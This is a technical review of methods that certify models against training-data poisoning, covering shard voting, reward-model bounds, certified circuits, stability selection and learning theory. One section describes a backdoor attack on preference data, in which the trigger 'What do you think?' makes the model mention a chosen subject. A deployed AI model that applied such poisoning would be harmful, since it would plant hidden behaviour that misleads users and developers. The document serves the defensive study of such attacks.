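Developers often train a model on human preferences to make it more helpful or less harmful. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a set of such comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs of answers.

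They split the data into 20 shards and ran the experiment with three small open models. The next table shows how often the first token was certified as stable and how many tokens at the start of a response were certified together, on average. The run-off is the second round of voting that Rezaei and colleagues introduced for classifiers.

| Model | Vote | First token stable, 1 edit | First token stable, 9 edits | Stable tokens, 1 edit | Stable tokens, 5 edits | Stable tokens, 9 edits |
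|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The paper's abstract reports stability over eight tokens for a single insertion or deletion, and only with the run-off. Eight tokens are about six English words, so most of a typical answer has no certificate even against one such edit.

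For validity, the harmful output was the helpful but potentially unsafe answer in each pair. The test was deliberately strict because it checked whether an attacker could make the model continue the unsafe answer, assuming the model had already written the beginning.

With five dataset edits, TPA certified for 99 percent of prompts that OLMo-1B could not produce the harmful first token, while stability voting certified the first token as stable for only 70 percent. With nine edits, TPA's figure fell to 55 percent for OLMo-1B, 39 percent for Qwen1.5-4B and 26 percent for Gemma2-2B.

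The multi-prompt program appears to do much better than TPA, but their figures for Gemma2-2B are inconsistent. With nine edits, TPA gives 26 percent and the multi-prompt program gives 95.5 percent. Ghitu and Wicker present the program's results of over 90 percent as one of their main findings. But if TPA's count is exact, as they claim, then an attacker could produce the harmful token for 74 percent of the prompts by choosing the right nine shards for each.

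These prompts are hardest to attack when 17 of the 20 networks agree on a harmless token and none chooses the harmful one. Even then, attacking any nine of the 17 succeeds, and such sets make up 14 percent of all possible sets of nine. Attacking nine shards chosen at random would therefore succeed on at least 10 percent of all the prompts on average. Attacking the best set would do at least as well, so at most 90 percent of the prompts can be safe.

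The results for the other two models fail the same check. This may be because the printed program lets the attacker edit only the shards that already vote for the harmful output, while the proof describes the opposite. The multi-prompt validity results need checking before anyone relies on them.

Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is much more secure than DPO, but they did not compare the two under matched conditions. The supervised experiment used tool calls and 500 shards, while the DPO experiments used free text, other models and 20 shards. Networks that choose among 150 tools will probably agree more often than networks that write sentences, whatever the training method.

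### A backdoor attack on the vote

The certificates assume the worst possible edits, so Ghitu and Wicker also measured what happens under a known attack. They altered about 10 percent of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen subject (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla). The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did.

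Voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness in token sampling. In the cases the paper highlights, the rate fell from between 40 and 48 percent for a single model to below 6 percent with voting. The highest single-model rate was for OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject, and voting reduced it from 48.9 to 5.7 percent. The attack had limited success on Gemma2-2B even without voting, and voting reduced that model's highest rate from 13.3 to 1.1 percent.

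The vote cannot certify outputs against this attack, because altering 10 percent of the data is enough to affect all 20 shards, and 20 votes can certify robustness to at most nine edits. The result shows only that one existing attack, which was not designed to defeat voting, mostly failed.

The improvement may come partly from shorter training as well as from the voting. The single model trained for 5,000 steps, but each network in the vote trained for only 250, so each of those networks may have learned the backdoor less thoroughly. Measuring the attack's success on one of the 20 networks alone would help separate the two effects.

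### Attackers who adapt during training

If a company keeps updating its model from user feedback, an attacker can see how the model responds to one piece of false feedback before choosing the next. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* contrasts this with static poisoning, where the attacker has to choose every edit before training begins.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. Their learner updates its parameters θ after every example. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker who knows the current parameters and everything that has happened so far. The attacker can send any example z within limits such as a maximum size.

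The guarantee is an upper limit on the model's average loss over a long period. Like the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, it doesn't show that any particular output stays the same. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss at the current parameters, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. For any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most

M = the largest value, over all θ and z, of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ),

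where E is the average over the possible next examples.

The loss at each step is at most M + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. Summing these bounds over many steps cancels, on average, every λ term except the first and last. If λ is bounded, the effect of those two terms on the average loss disappears as the number of steps grows, leaving M as the upper bound.

Suppose a learner is estimating an average. All the honest data are 0, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new example. One example in ten comes from an attacker, who can send any number between −1 and 1. If the loss is θ² and λ(θ) is 8θ², the bound is about 0.018. An attacker who always sends 1 causes an average loss of about 0.015, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

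The difficult part is finding a function λ that gives a low bound. Bose and colleagues used quadratic functions, for which a computer can find a good λ efficiently. Their method works for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, but they left deep networks to future work.

One of their tests used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness. The researchers used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, reduced the list to 30 dimensions, and trained a linear model to predict the scores. Developers use such "reward models" to train language models, so false scores in the dataset could affect what those language models learn.

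The bound depended strongly on the learning rate and on regularisation, which pulls the parameters back towards zero and so gradually reduces the effect of earlier poisoned data. Both the bound and actual attacks showed that some settings left the reward model vulnerable, so the researchers used the bound to choose safer ones. ServiceNow's article says the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement learning, but in practice these are usually large neural networks, which the proof does not yet cover.

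### Post-training from comparisons alone

Limiting how much information from the data reaches the model also limits the influence of each example. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BBoxER that does this. An algorithm proposes a small random change to a model, tests whether the changed model does better than the best one so far on the whole training set, and receives only the yes-or-no result. After 150 such comparisons, the final model depends on the data only through 150 yes-or-no answers.

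A few edits can affect the final model only if they reverse at least one comparison. Labiad and colleagues analyse the case where s people each vote for one of the two models. If an attacker can change up to m votes in each of b comparisons, their theorem limits the chance that the final model changes to

b(2m + 1) / √(2πs).

The randomness here comes from the votes. If they behave like fair coin tosses, about 2m of the possible totals are close enough to a tie for the attacker to reverse the result. Each of these totals has a probability of about 2/√(2πs), so together they have a probability of about 4m/√(2πs). The theorem has 2m + 1 in place of 4m, so the published limit may be too low by up to a factor of two.

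Even the published limit is too weak to be useful at the scale of the experiments. The main training set, GSM8K, has 7,473 school mathematics problems. With 150 comparisons and one changed vote, the formula gives a limit of 2.08 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would require about 13 million votes per comparison. A company with that many users could collect them, but the limit would still cover only one changed vote in each comparison.

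The method improves models, though less than ordinary fine-tuning. With 150 comparisons, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.0 to 82.9 percent for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, but only from 77.3 to 77.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a separate test on a Llama model, 1,200 comparisons added 3.9 points, while five passes of ordinary fine-tuning added 7.9. Each comparison requires running the model on the whole training set, but the method needs much less memory than ordinary training. Unlike voting over shards, it produces a single model, so running that model takes no more compute than before.

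A completed run could provide a stronger guarantee than the theorem. As in the choice between models X and Y, replacing one training problem changes the lead in a comparison by at most two. If the smallest lead in the 150 comparisons were 12 problems, five replacements could not reverse any of them. The algorithm would then propose the same changes in the same order and end with the same model, so every output of that model would be certified. But the smallest lead determines the radius for the whole run, and some leads are likely to be small because Labiad and colleagues compare models that differ only slightly.

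## Experiments on selection: certifying what is chosen from a set of examples

The language-model experiments used the dataset to train the model. Selection starts with a finished model and uses a set of examples to choose something about it. The company's choice between models X and Y is a simple case. The definition of a certificate is the same, but smoothing takes much less computation because none of its thousand runs involves training.

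The main application so far is circuit discovery, such as finding the part of a network that recognises crocodiles. A common method scores every component on each picture, averages the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction K in each layer. Researchers then switch off the other components and check whether the network still recognises crocodiles.

### How circuits depend on the examples

A fixed cutoff makes the result sensitive to small changes. If a layer has 1,000 channels and K is 0.3, the channels ranked 300th and 301st may have almost the same score, and replacing one picture can swap them.

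The scores themselves are also noisy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods that measure a component's causal effect on the network's output. Even when they computed the effect exactly, it varied widely from one input to the next. Faster methods such as Edge Attribution Patching only approximate the effect, which adds error. When they averaged these scores over a dataset to find circuits, small changes to the data or the settings produced very different circuits.

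### How Certified Circuits works

Anani and colleagues apply random deletion to this problem, using the discovery method as the base procedure, and count how often that method includes each component. As before, they use a first batch of runs to choose a tentative verdict, here "in" or "out" for each component, and test it on a fresh batch of 1,000 runs. A component passes if the test shows that the true frequency of its verdict is above a threshold τ. Otherwise, the certification procedure abstains on it.

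The certified circuit consists of the components marked "in" and the connections between them.

The test is strict because it has to hold for all components at once. With 3,840 components, τ = 0.95 and an overall error probability of 0.001, a verdict has to occur in at least 982 of the 1,000 runs, so the method abstains on a component that 97 percent of runs include.

All certified components have the same radius, given by the deletion formula with τ in place of μ. The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a radius of 1. A threshold of 0.9 would have given the same radius, so the experiments used a stricter agreement threshold than the certificate needed.

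The March 2026 preprint states the theorem for "fewer than r" edits, which at r = 1 would mean no edits, but the proof covers r edits. It shows that the majority verdict on a component stays the same, although an edit might still move the component from "in" to "abstain".

### Results on images

The main experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate channels. Each class had 50 images, of which each run kept about 20. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit on the images used to select it and on four other collections: blurred images (ImageNet-C), objects in unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV), natural photographs that classifiers mislabel (ImageNet-A), and objects outside ImageNet's classes (ImageNet-O).

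The table gives the results for "relevance" scoring, which rates a channel by its contribution to the network's output. Each circuit has the size that gave it the highest accuracy on that collection.

| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
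| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

Removing two thirds of a network raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 7 to 94 percent, which seems odd. One possible reason is that the crocodile circuit's accuracy counts only pictures of crocodiles, so a network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent. The preprint reports that certified circuits did worse on images from other classes and presents this as evidence that they are more specific to their own class, but a general bias towards answering "crocodile" would have the same effect. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often the circuit classifies other things as crocodiles.

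The ImageNet-O figures are especially hard to interpret because none of ImageNet's labels is correct for those objects.

The gains also depend on the scoring rule. When the discovery method ranked channels by how strongly they respond to the images ("activation"), certification raised accuracy only from 80 to 82 percent on ImageNet, but from 20 to 36 percent on ImageNet-A. With a third rule, which ranks the channels separately for each image and combines the rankings, certification added one point on ImageNet and four on ImageNet-A. The preprint had reported a rise from 47 to 83 percent on ImageNet for this third rule. The conference version reports 81 to 82 percent, because the ordinary circuit does much better than in the preprint.

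The gains were small on ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from transformer layers like those in language models. Its ordinary and certified circuits differed in peak accuracy by at most about two points on each of the five collections. The large improvements therefore came mainly from relevance scoring on ResNets.

### Majority voting, running time and repeat runs

Some of the improvement might come from averaging over many runs. To test this, Anani and colleagues built a circuit by plain majority vote, keeping every component that more than half of the same 1,000 runs included. This circuit beat the ordinary one but did clearly worse than the certified one on all five collections, with the largest gaps on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A.

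Averaging helps, and dropping components with split votes helps further. A developer could apply the same strict threshold without certifying the result, so the comparison supports the threshold as a way of choosing components even when no one needs a certificate.

Certification adds little running time. Finding one ordinary circuit took 1.007 seconds on a graphics processor, and repeating the whole process 1,000 times took about 1,007 seconds. But each image's scores are the same in every run that includes it, so computing them once and reusing them reduced the total to 2.42 seconds.

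This reuse works only when the discovery method computes scores separately for each example and then combines them. A method that prunes the network step by step, checking the whole dataset each time, would have to start over for every sample.

The researchers also repeated the certification 40 times with different random deletions and compared the resulting circuits. On average, two circuits for the same class shared 97.3 percent of the channels that appeared in either. The other 2.7 percent, which would be about 35 channels in a pair with about 1,300 between them, appeared in only one circuit even though nobody had edited the dataset. These channels are presumably borderline, passing the test in one set of 1,000 runs and failing it in another.

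### Language circuits and the empty samples

The reported radii are much larger in the language experiments. These used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and three tasks with short, formulaic prompts. In IOI (indirect object identification), the model is given a prompt in which Jessica and Rachel went somewhere and Rachel gave a drink to someone, and it should name Jessica. IOI-Hard uses longer versions of such prompts. In Greater-Than, the prompt says that a war lasted from 1799 to some year, and the model should answer 1800.

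The components here are 32,491 connections between parts of the model. The discovery method was EAP-IG, a refinement of Edge Attribution Patching. Each task had 100 prompts for discovery, 100 for testing, and 100 with distracting text.

On IOI and Greater-Than, the certified circuits reached 100 percent accuracy with and without distractions. They needed between a tenth and half as many connections as the ordinary circuits to reach their best accuracy. On IOI-Hard with distractions, the best certified circuit scored 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for the best ordinary one.

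Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the most accurate one for each test, which gives the certified circuits a slight advantage. This probably matters little, because circuits with radii of 42, 50 and 59 had almost identical accuracy.

A radius of 59 means that replacing 59 of the 100 prompts would not change any certified verdict. This radius comes from setting p to 0.99, which leaves one prompt in a sample on average. About 37 percent of samples contain no prompts, another 37 percent contain exactly one, and only 26 percent contain two or more.

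The theorem itself allows empty samples, because Huang and colleagues define it for all finite sequences, including the empty one. The discovery method only has to return some fixed circuit when it receives no data.

A verdict is certified only if it occurs in more than 85 percent of samples, but only 63 percent of samples are non-empty. Every certified verdict must therefore match the one the method gives for an empty sample. If the method returned an empty circuit for an empty sample, it could select any given connection in at most 63 percent of samples, and the certified circuit would be empty too. The reported circuits are not empty, so the software must handle empty samples some other way.

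The paper does not say what the software does when there is no data, though its conference listing links to public code where readers could check. The software might include every connection by default. If so, the theorem would hold, but 37 points of the agreement would come from the default rather than the prompts.

It might instead discard empty samples and draw new ones. The stated radii would then be too large, because the samples would no longer come from independent deletion. The proof can be adapted to this case. With n prompts, the share of non-empty samples that avoid all r replaced prompts is

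(p^r − p^n) / (1 − p^n),

and this share has to exceed 1.5 − τ. The next table shows the result for n = 100.

| Deletion probability | Threshold τ | Empty samples | Stated radius | Radius if the software redraws empty samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.6% | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6% | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 37% | 42 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 37% | 50 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 37% | 59 | 33 |

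The radii of 8 and 9 are safe either way. The published description doesn't settle whether the larger ones are valid.

If the radii of 50 and 59 are valid, IOI and Greater-Than can never have opposite certified verdicts on the same connection under the same settings. This is because a mixture of 50 IOI prompts and 50 Greater-Than prompts is 50 substitutions away from each original dataset. If a connection were certified "in" for IOI and "out" for Greater-Than at a radius of 50, the majority verdict on the mixture would have to be both "in" and "out", which is impossible. The two circuits can therefore differ only because the method abstains on some connections for one task and not for the other. This makes such a large radius a poor fit for circuits that are meant to explain a specific behaviour.

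The high agreement is also surprising given what Méloux and colleagues found about single inputs. When most non-empty samples contain one prompt, a connection can be certified "in" only if it matters for nearly every prompt taken alone. The prompts in these tasks follow fixed templates, which may be why a core of connections is so consistent. The treatment of empty samples could also inflate the agreement.

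### Larger radii on images

The image experiments give clearer evidence that large radii are possible. Anani and colleagues repeated the ResNet-101 tests with 50 to 1,000 images per class and radii up to 59.

With 50 images, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59. At a deletion probability of 0.99, about 61 percent of samples from a dataset this size are empty. The radius of 59 is also larger than the dataset, so a result certified at that radius would stay the same even if every crocodile were replaced with a picture of something else, and it therefore can't depend on anything specific to crocodiles.

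With 100 images, accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary circuit up to a radius of 5, and with 500 images it was stable up to a radius of 11. With 1,000 images, the certified circuits at a radius of 59 were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all five collections. At that radius, a sample contains about ten images on average, and about one sample in 23,000 is empty. The certificate covers replacing roughly 6 percent of the images, which is a meaningful but believable amount.

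### Stability under edits and accuracy on new data

The main image certificates cover one edit to a set of 50 images. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-A replaces all 50, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about accuracy there. The gains on unfamiliar images are experimental results, and the proof would still hold if accuracy had fallen instead.

The proof does not support the preprint's claim that abstention gives circuits that "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". Random deletion can expose a feature that depends on a few of the images, but not one that all the images share. For example, if every crocodile in the dataset is lying in water, channels that detect water will score highly in nearly every sample, and the method will certify them.

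The researchers also reran the discovery method on each of the four shifted collections. The certified circuits usually overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than the ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where results varied widely for both kinds. This too is an observation about particular datasets, made at the circuit sizes where the certified circuits had the largest accuracy advantage.

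*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee for circuits. It computes confidence intervals for how faithfully a proposed circuit accounts for a model's behaviour when researchers intervene on its components. The intervals remain valid even if the researchers look at the results as they come in and decide when to stop. In tests on GPT-2 Small's IOI circuits, the intervals confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. A circuit's fidelity does not guarantee that it would stay the same if someone replaced a few prompts, or vice versa.

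### Stability selection

Statisticians used repeated subsampling for selection well before anyone applied it to circuits. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) addresses problems such as finding which of thousands of genes are related to a disease. Ordinary selection methods tend to pick too many variables in such cases, and it is hard to know how many of them are false positives.

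Their procedure runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that it selects often enough. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains, they recommended 100 subsamples and a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. If there are m variables, the method selects q of them on average in each subsample, and the threshold is π, then the expected number of false selections is at most

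q² / ((2π − 1)m).

Suppose a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables each time it runs. The expected number of false selections is at most 3.1 with a threshold of 0.9 and at most 12.5 with a threshold of 0.6.

The bound assumes that the method is at least as good as random guessing and that it treats all irrelevant variables alike, so that each is equally likely to be selected. The second assumption often fails in practice, because the method is more likely to select an irrelevant variable that is correlated with a relevant one.

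Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the procedure to draw the subsamples in pairs that share no examples. The original bound then holds for any number of pairs, even one. They also proved bounds that need neither assumption, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes. To do this, they redefined an error as selecting a variable that the method would rarely select from a random half of the data, whether or not that variable is truly irrelevant.

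Stability selection and Certified Circuits both delete data at random, count selections and apply a threshold, but their guarantees are very different. Stability selection limits the average number of mistakes over datasets drawn from the same population. It gives almost no protection against deliberate edits. Each example is in half of the subsamples, so an attacker who replaces one example could, in the worst case, change the selections in half of the subsamples and reduce a variable's selection rate from 95 percent to 45 percent.

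A certificate does not limit false selections, because an irrelevant variable may happen to correlate strongly with the disease in one large dataset and remain selected after many edits to it.

Both methods can also miss interchangeable components. If two neurons carry the same information, the base procedure may choose one in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Neither then reaches the threshold, so the result omits both even though every run included one of them.

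### The inflated argmax

When two options are nearly tied, a procedure can return both instead of choosing one or abstaining. The inflated argmax, which Soloff, Barber and Willett introduced for classifiers, takes a score for each option and a tolerance ε, and returns the best option along with any others that are close enough. If a change to the data moves the list of scores by less than ε, the sets returned before and after the change are guaranteed to share at least one option.

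With two options, the rule returns both if their scores differ by less than ε/√2. Suppose the company scores each model by the share of questions it wins and sets ε = 0.1. The rule then returns both models if their shares differ by less than about 0.07. At 56 to 44, the shares differ by 0.12, so the rule returns only X.

One substitution moves the pair of shares by at most 0.014, so seven move it by less than 0.1, and X is certain to remain in the set. For instance, the tally could change to 49 to 51, and the rule would return both models. The certificate for the plain choice covered only five substitutions, but it guaranteed that X would remain the only choice.

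Most selection methods do not limit the effect of one example this neatly. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) therefore runs the method on many random subsamples and scores each model by the share of runs that select it. The guarantee is that, for all but a small fraction of the examples, removing any one of them leaves a set of selected models that overlaps with the original set. This is weaker than a certificate, which must hold for every possible edit within the radius.

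In the paper's experiments, methods that returned a single model, even those that used subsampling, were less stable than methods that could return several. At similar levels of worst-case stability, the inflated argmax returned smaller sets than a rule that always returns the top k models, and it did better on a score that rewards small sets containing the correct model. It can do this because it returns only one model when there is a clear winner.

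## Abstention and the limits of certification: theorems and measurements

The inflated argmax returns two options when the evidence does not clearly favor one. Most certified methods instead abstain or return an answer without a certificate. A stricter agreement threshold or a larger radius strengthens the guarantee but reduces the number of decisions that receive it.

With random deletion, for example, the proof covers r edits only if the leading output's share of the runs exceeds 1.5 − p^r. At p = 0.95, covering one edit requires 55 percent agreement, five edits 73 percent, and eleven edits 93 percent.

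Certified Circuits applies one threshold τ to every component, which makes the trade-off sharper. At p = 0.95, a channel that 93 percent of runs include gets a radius of 8 if τ is 0.85 and no verdict if τ is 0.95. Basing each channel's radius on its own agreement across runs would avoid this, and with 1,000 runs the same channel would get a radius of about 9.

### Why a decision goes uncertified

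A channel can meet the threshold and still fail the test because the user has not run the procedure often enough. Suppose τ is 0.95 and 96 percent of all possible runs would include the channel. It will appear in about 960 of 1,000 runs, but the test for ResNet-101's 3,840 channels requires 982. The channel would need about 12,000 runs to have an even chance of passing.

Unanimous verdicts need far fewer runs. Anani and colleagues calculate that 53 runs are enough for all 3,840 channels at τ = 0.7, and 154 at τ = 0.9. The binomial formula gives 43 and 144, so their figures presumably include ten initial runs for choosing which verdict to test.

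If only 60 percent of runs include a channel, more runs will confirm the split rather than resolve it, because the selection depends on which examples are present. The remedy is a larger dataset, a less sensitive base procedure or a smaller radius.

Some methods never abstain. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), for example, returns a prediction even when a single edit could change it, and the certificate then has a radius of zero.

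Certified accuracy does not distinguish these cases. Suppose a smoothed classifier's most frequent answer is right for 80 of 100 test images. At the chosen radius, it certifies 60 of the right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its certified accuracy is 60%. Of the 20 right answers without a certificate, 12 have votes too split to certify and 8 only need more runs.

| Response to an uncertified image | Images answered | Right answers | Accuracy on answered images | Certified accuracy |
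|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the most frequent answer | 100 | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| Abstain | 65 | 60 | 92% | 60% |
| Abstain, after enough extra runs | 73 | 68 | 93% | 68% |

Abstaining raises the accuracy on answered images from 80 to 92 percent without improving the classifier, so the 92 percent means little without the abstention rate. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it divides by all 100 images. However, it counts abstentions, uncertified correct answers and wrong answers as equally bad, and they may not be equally bad for a bank or a hospital.

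For circuits, abstentions apply to parts of the network rather than to test images. The reduced network still makes a prediction for every image, so abstaining lowers the measured accuracy only if the missing channels were useful.

### Measured abstention rates

Anani and colleagues measured how often their method abstains on ResNet-101 with τ = 0.95 and K = 0.60, meaning that the discovery method kept 60 percent of the channels in each run. With 50 images per class, abstention rose to between 50 and 75 percent of the channels as the radius grew past about three. With 500 images per class, it stayed below 30 percent at every radius from 1 to 11.

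The number of images left in each run accounts for most of the difference. A radius of 11 requires a deletion probability of about 0.95, which leaves two or three images out of 50 but 25 out of 500. The main experiments, with 50 images and a radius of one, left about 20 in each run, so using 500 images allowed a radius of 11 with a similar amount of data per run.

With 50 images, nearly 8 percent of the runs at this deletion probability are empty. That is more than the 5 percent disagreement that τ = 0.95 allows, so empty samples cause the same problem here as in the language experiments.

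The share of channels certified "in" stayed roughly constant as the radius grew, so the additional abstentions must have come mostly from channels that had been "out". With 50 images, accuracy still fell sharply, so the method was probably certifying different channels as well as fewer.

When the researchers chose the best K separately for each radius and dataset size, accuracy fell less, and the best circuits became smaller as the radius increased. Even with 500 images, an abstention rate just under 30 percent would leave more than a thousand of the 3,840 channels undecided.

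### What the circuit theorem keeps fixed

In Theorem 3.1, Anani and colleagues claim that every "in" or "out" verdict stays the same for any dataset within r edits. Their proof, in Appendix A, covers only the majority behind the verdict, which requires more than half of the runs, whereas the verdict itself requires a share above τ.

The deletion bound gives the size of the gap. If a share μ of the runs on D include a component, then at least μ − 1 + p^r of the runs on the edited dataset include it. For this to guarantee an "in" verdict, it has to be above τ, which means

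μ > τ + 1 − p^r.

In the main image experiments, τ is 0.95, p is 0.6 and r is 1, so μ would have to be above 1.35, which is impossible because μ is a probability.

The stronger claim is false for some discovery methods, so a better proof would not close the gap. Suppose a method includes a certain channel unless the sample contains a picture of a snake. On 50 pictures of crocodiles, every run includes the channel, and the verdict is "in". If one crocodile picture is replaced with a snake picture, and the snake is in the sample in 40 percent of runs, only 60 percent of runs include the channel. That is still a majority, but the verdict changes from "in" to "abstain".

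The same bound sets a minimum number of edits needed to reverse a verdict from "in" to "out", since the component's share of the runs would have to fall from above 95 percent to below 5 percent. The table gives the number of edits that each guarantee covers when τ is 0.95.

| Deletion probability | "In" cannot become "out" | The majority stays the same | A unanimous "in" stays "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
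| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 59 | 5 |

The certified circuit can also gain components. A channel that appears in 94 percent of runs has no verdict on the original dataset, and one edit might raise its share above 95 percent. Theorem 3.1 covers only components that already have a verdict, so even its stronger wording would not support the claim that the whole circuit "provably remains unchanged". Someone who edits one picture and repeats the certification may find channels missing or added. At these settings, though, no channel can move from "in" to "out", apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

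Voting over shards makes an abstaining verdict easier to keep stable, because each insertion or deletion lowers the certified radius by at most one. Suppose the bank returns a decision only if its radius is at least 10. The vote of 61 to 30 to 9 has a radius of 15, so the bank still returns A after any five insertions or deletions, which leave the radius at 10 or more. Ten further edits could make the bank abstain but could not make B win.

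Gao and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining a certifying learner as one that returns a label and the number of edits that label is guaranteed to survive. The number itself may change after an edit. They also require the guarantee to hold when the label is wrong. If it had to hold only for correct labels, a learner already known to resist b edits on most inputs could return b with every prediction.

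### When learning is possible under attack

Each certificate above concerns one dataset. Learning theorists ask more generally whether, for a given class of rules, any learner can be accurate on most new inputs when an attacker picks the input first and then edits the training data. The usual starting point is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), in which a learner can reach any desired accuracy with high probability, given enough clean examples. Gao and colleagues also assume that some rule in the class is always right on clean data.

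Under these assumptions, they proved that any learnable class is still learnable with certificates if the number of replaced examples, b, is a vanishing fraction of the number of examples, n. In the simplest version of the proof, the learner divides the data into √(bn) shards of √(n/b) examples each, trains a model on each shard, and has the models vote. Suppose b grows as √n. With 10,000 examples and 100 replacements, there are 1,000 shards of 10 examples, and the attacker can alter a tenth of the shards. With 100 million examples and 10,000 replacements, there are a million shards of 100 examples, and the attacker can alter one in a hundred. As n grows, the individual models improve and the attacker can alter a smaller share of them.

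The proof requires a lot of data. To guarantee at most 12 percent error, it uses a base learner with 1 percent error. If the base learner needs 1,000 examples to reach that error, the dataset size n must be at least a million times the number of replacements b, so resisting 100 replacements takes at least 100 million examples. The proof was not designed to use little data, so a real system may need far fewer.

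A single model is enough against an attacker who cannot predict the learner's random choices. The learner trains on √(n/b) examples chosen at random, where n is the number of examples in the dataset and b is the number of replacements. With a million examples and 100 replacements, it trains on 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is a replacement is at most 1 percent. This learner gives no certificate, because anyone who knew which examples it had chosen could replace those.

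If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, however small, the guarantee can fail completely. Gao and colleagues show this for linear classifiers with positive points on one circle and negative points on another directly below it. To make the learner misclassify a point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane through the centre now separates the two classes, so the altered data look exactly like clean data from a different rule. A learner that can learn every such rule from clean data will learn this one and get the chosen point wrong. With enough examples, the attacker can do this for almost any point, and the error under attack approaches 100 percent.

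### The best achievable error

A learner can avoid this result by accepting some error on clean data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved that if the attacker can replace a fraction η of the examples, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to ηd. The factor d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination.

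Their learner sets its shard size from η alone. With η = 1 percent, each shard has about 14 examples, so a training set of 50,000 makes about 3,500 shards, and the attacker's 500 replacements can affect at most a seventh of them. A larger training set gives more shards of the same size, so the model trained on each shard never learns the fine detail that the attack on the circles exploits. For the same reason, accuracy on clean data may stop improving as the training set grows.

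A simple case shows why no learner can do much better. Suppose ten rare types of loan applicant each make up 0.5 percent of the bank's file, and knowing how one type repays reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who may replace 1 percent of the file can remove every past loan of the same type as the applicant being judged, so the learner has to guess. The ten types make up 5 percent of applicants, so guessing adds about 2.5 percentage points to the error. A longer file does not help if the attacker can still replace the same share of it.

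The upper and lower bounds differ by a large constant factor, which Hanneke and colleagues did not try to reduce. The upper bound is also uninformative for large neural networks, because their VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of weights. With a million weights, the bound would be informative only if the attacker controlled less than about one example in a million. The lower bound concerns the worst distribution for a class, and real data may be easier.

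The theorem again assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule instead has error rate OPT, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times ηd. Without an attacker, the constant in front of OPT can be 1. They prove that a deterministic learner under attack cannot get this constant below 2.

For example, suppose identical loan applications end in repayment half the time, and the learner predicts the more common outcome in its training data. Any fixed prediction is wrong half the time. But the count is usually close to a tie, so an attacker who knows how the next loan will end can make the wrong outcome the majority with a few edits, raising the error to nearly 100 percent. This work does not establish whether a randomised learner could avoid this doubling.

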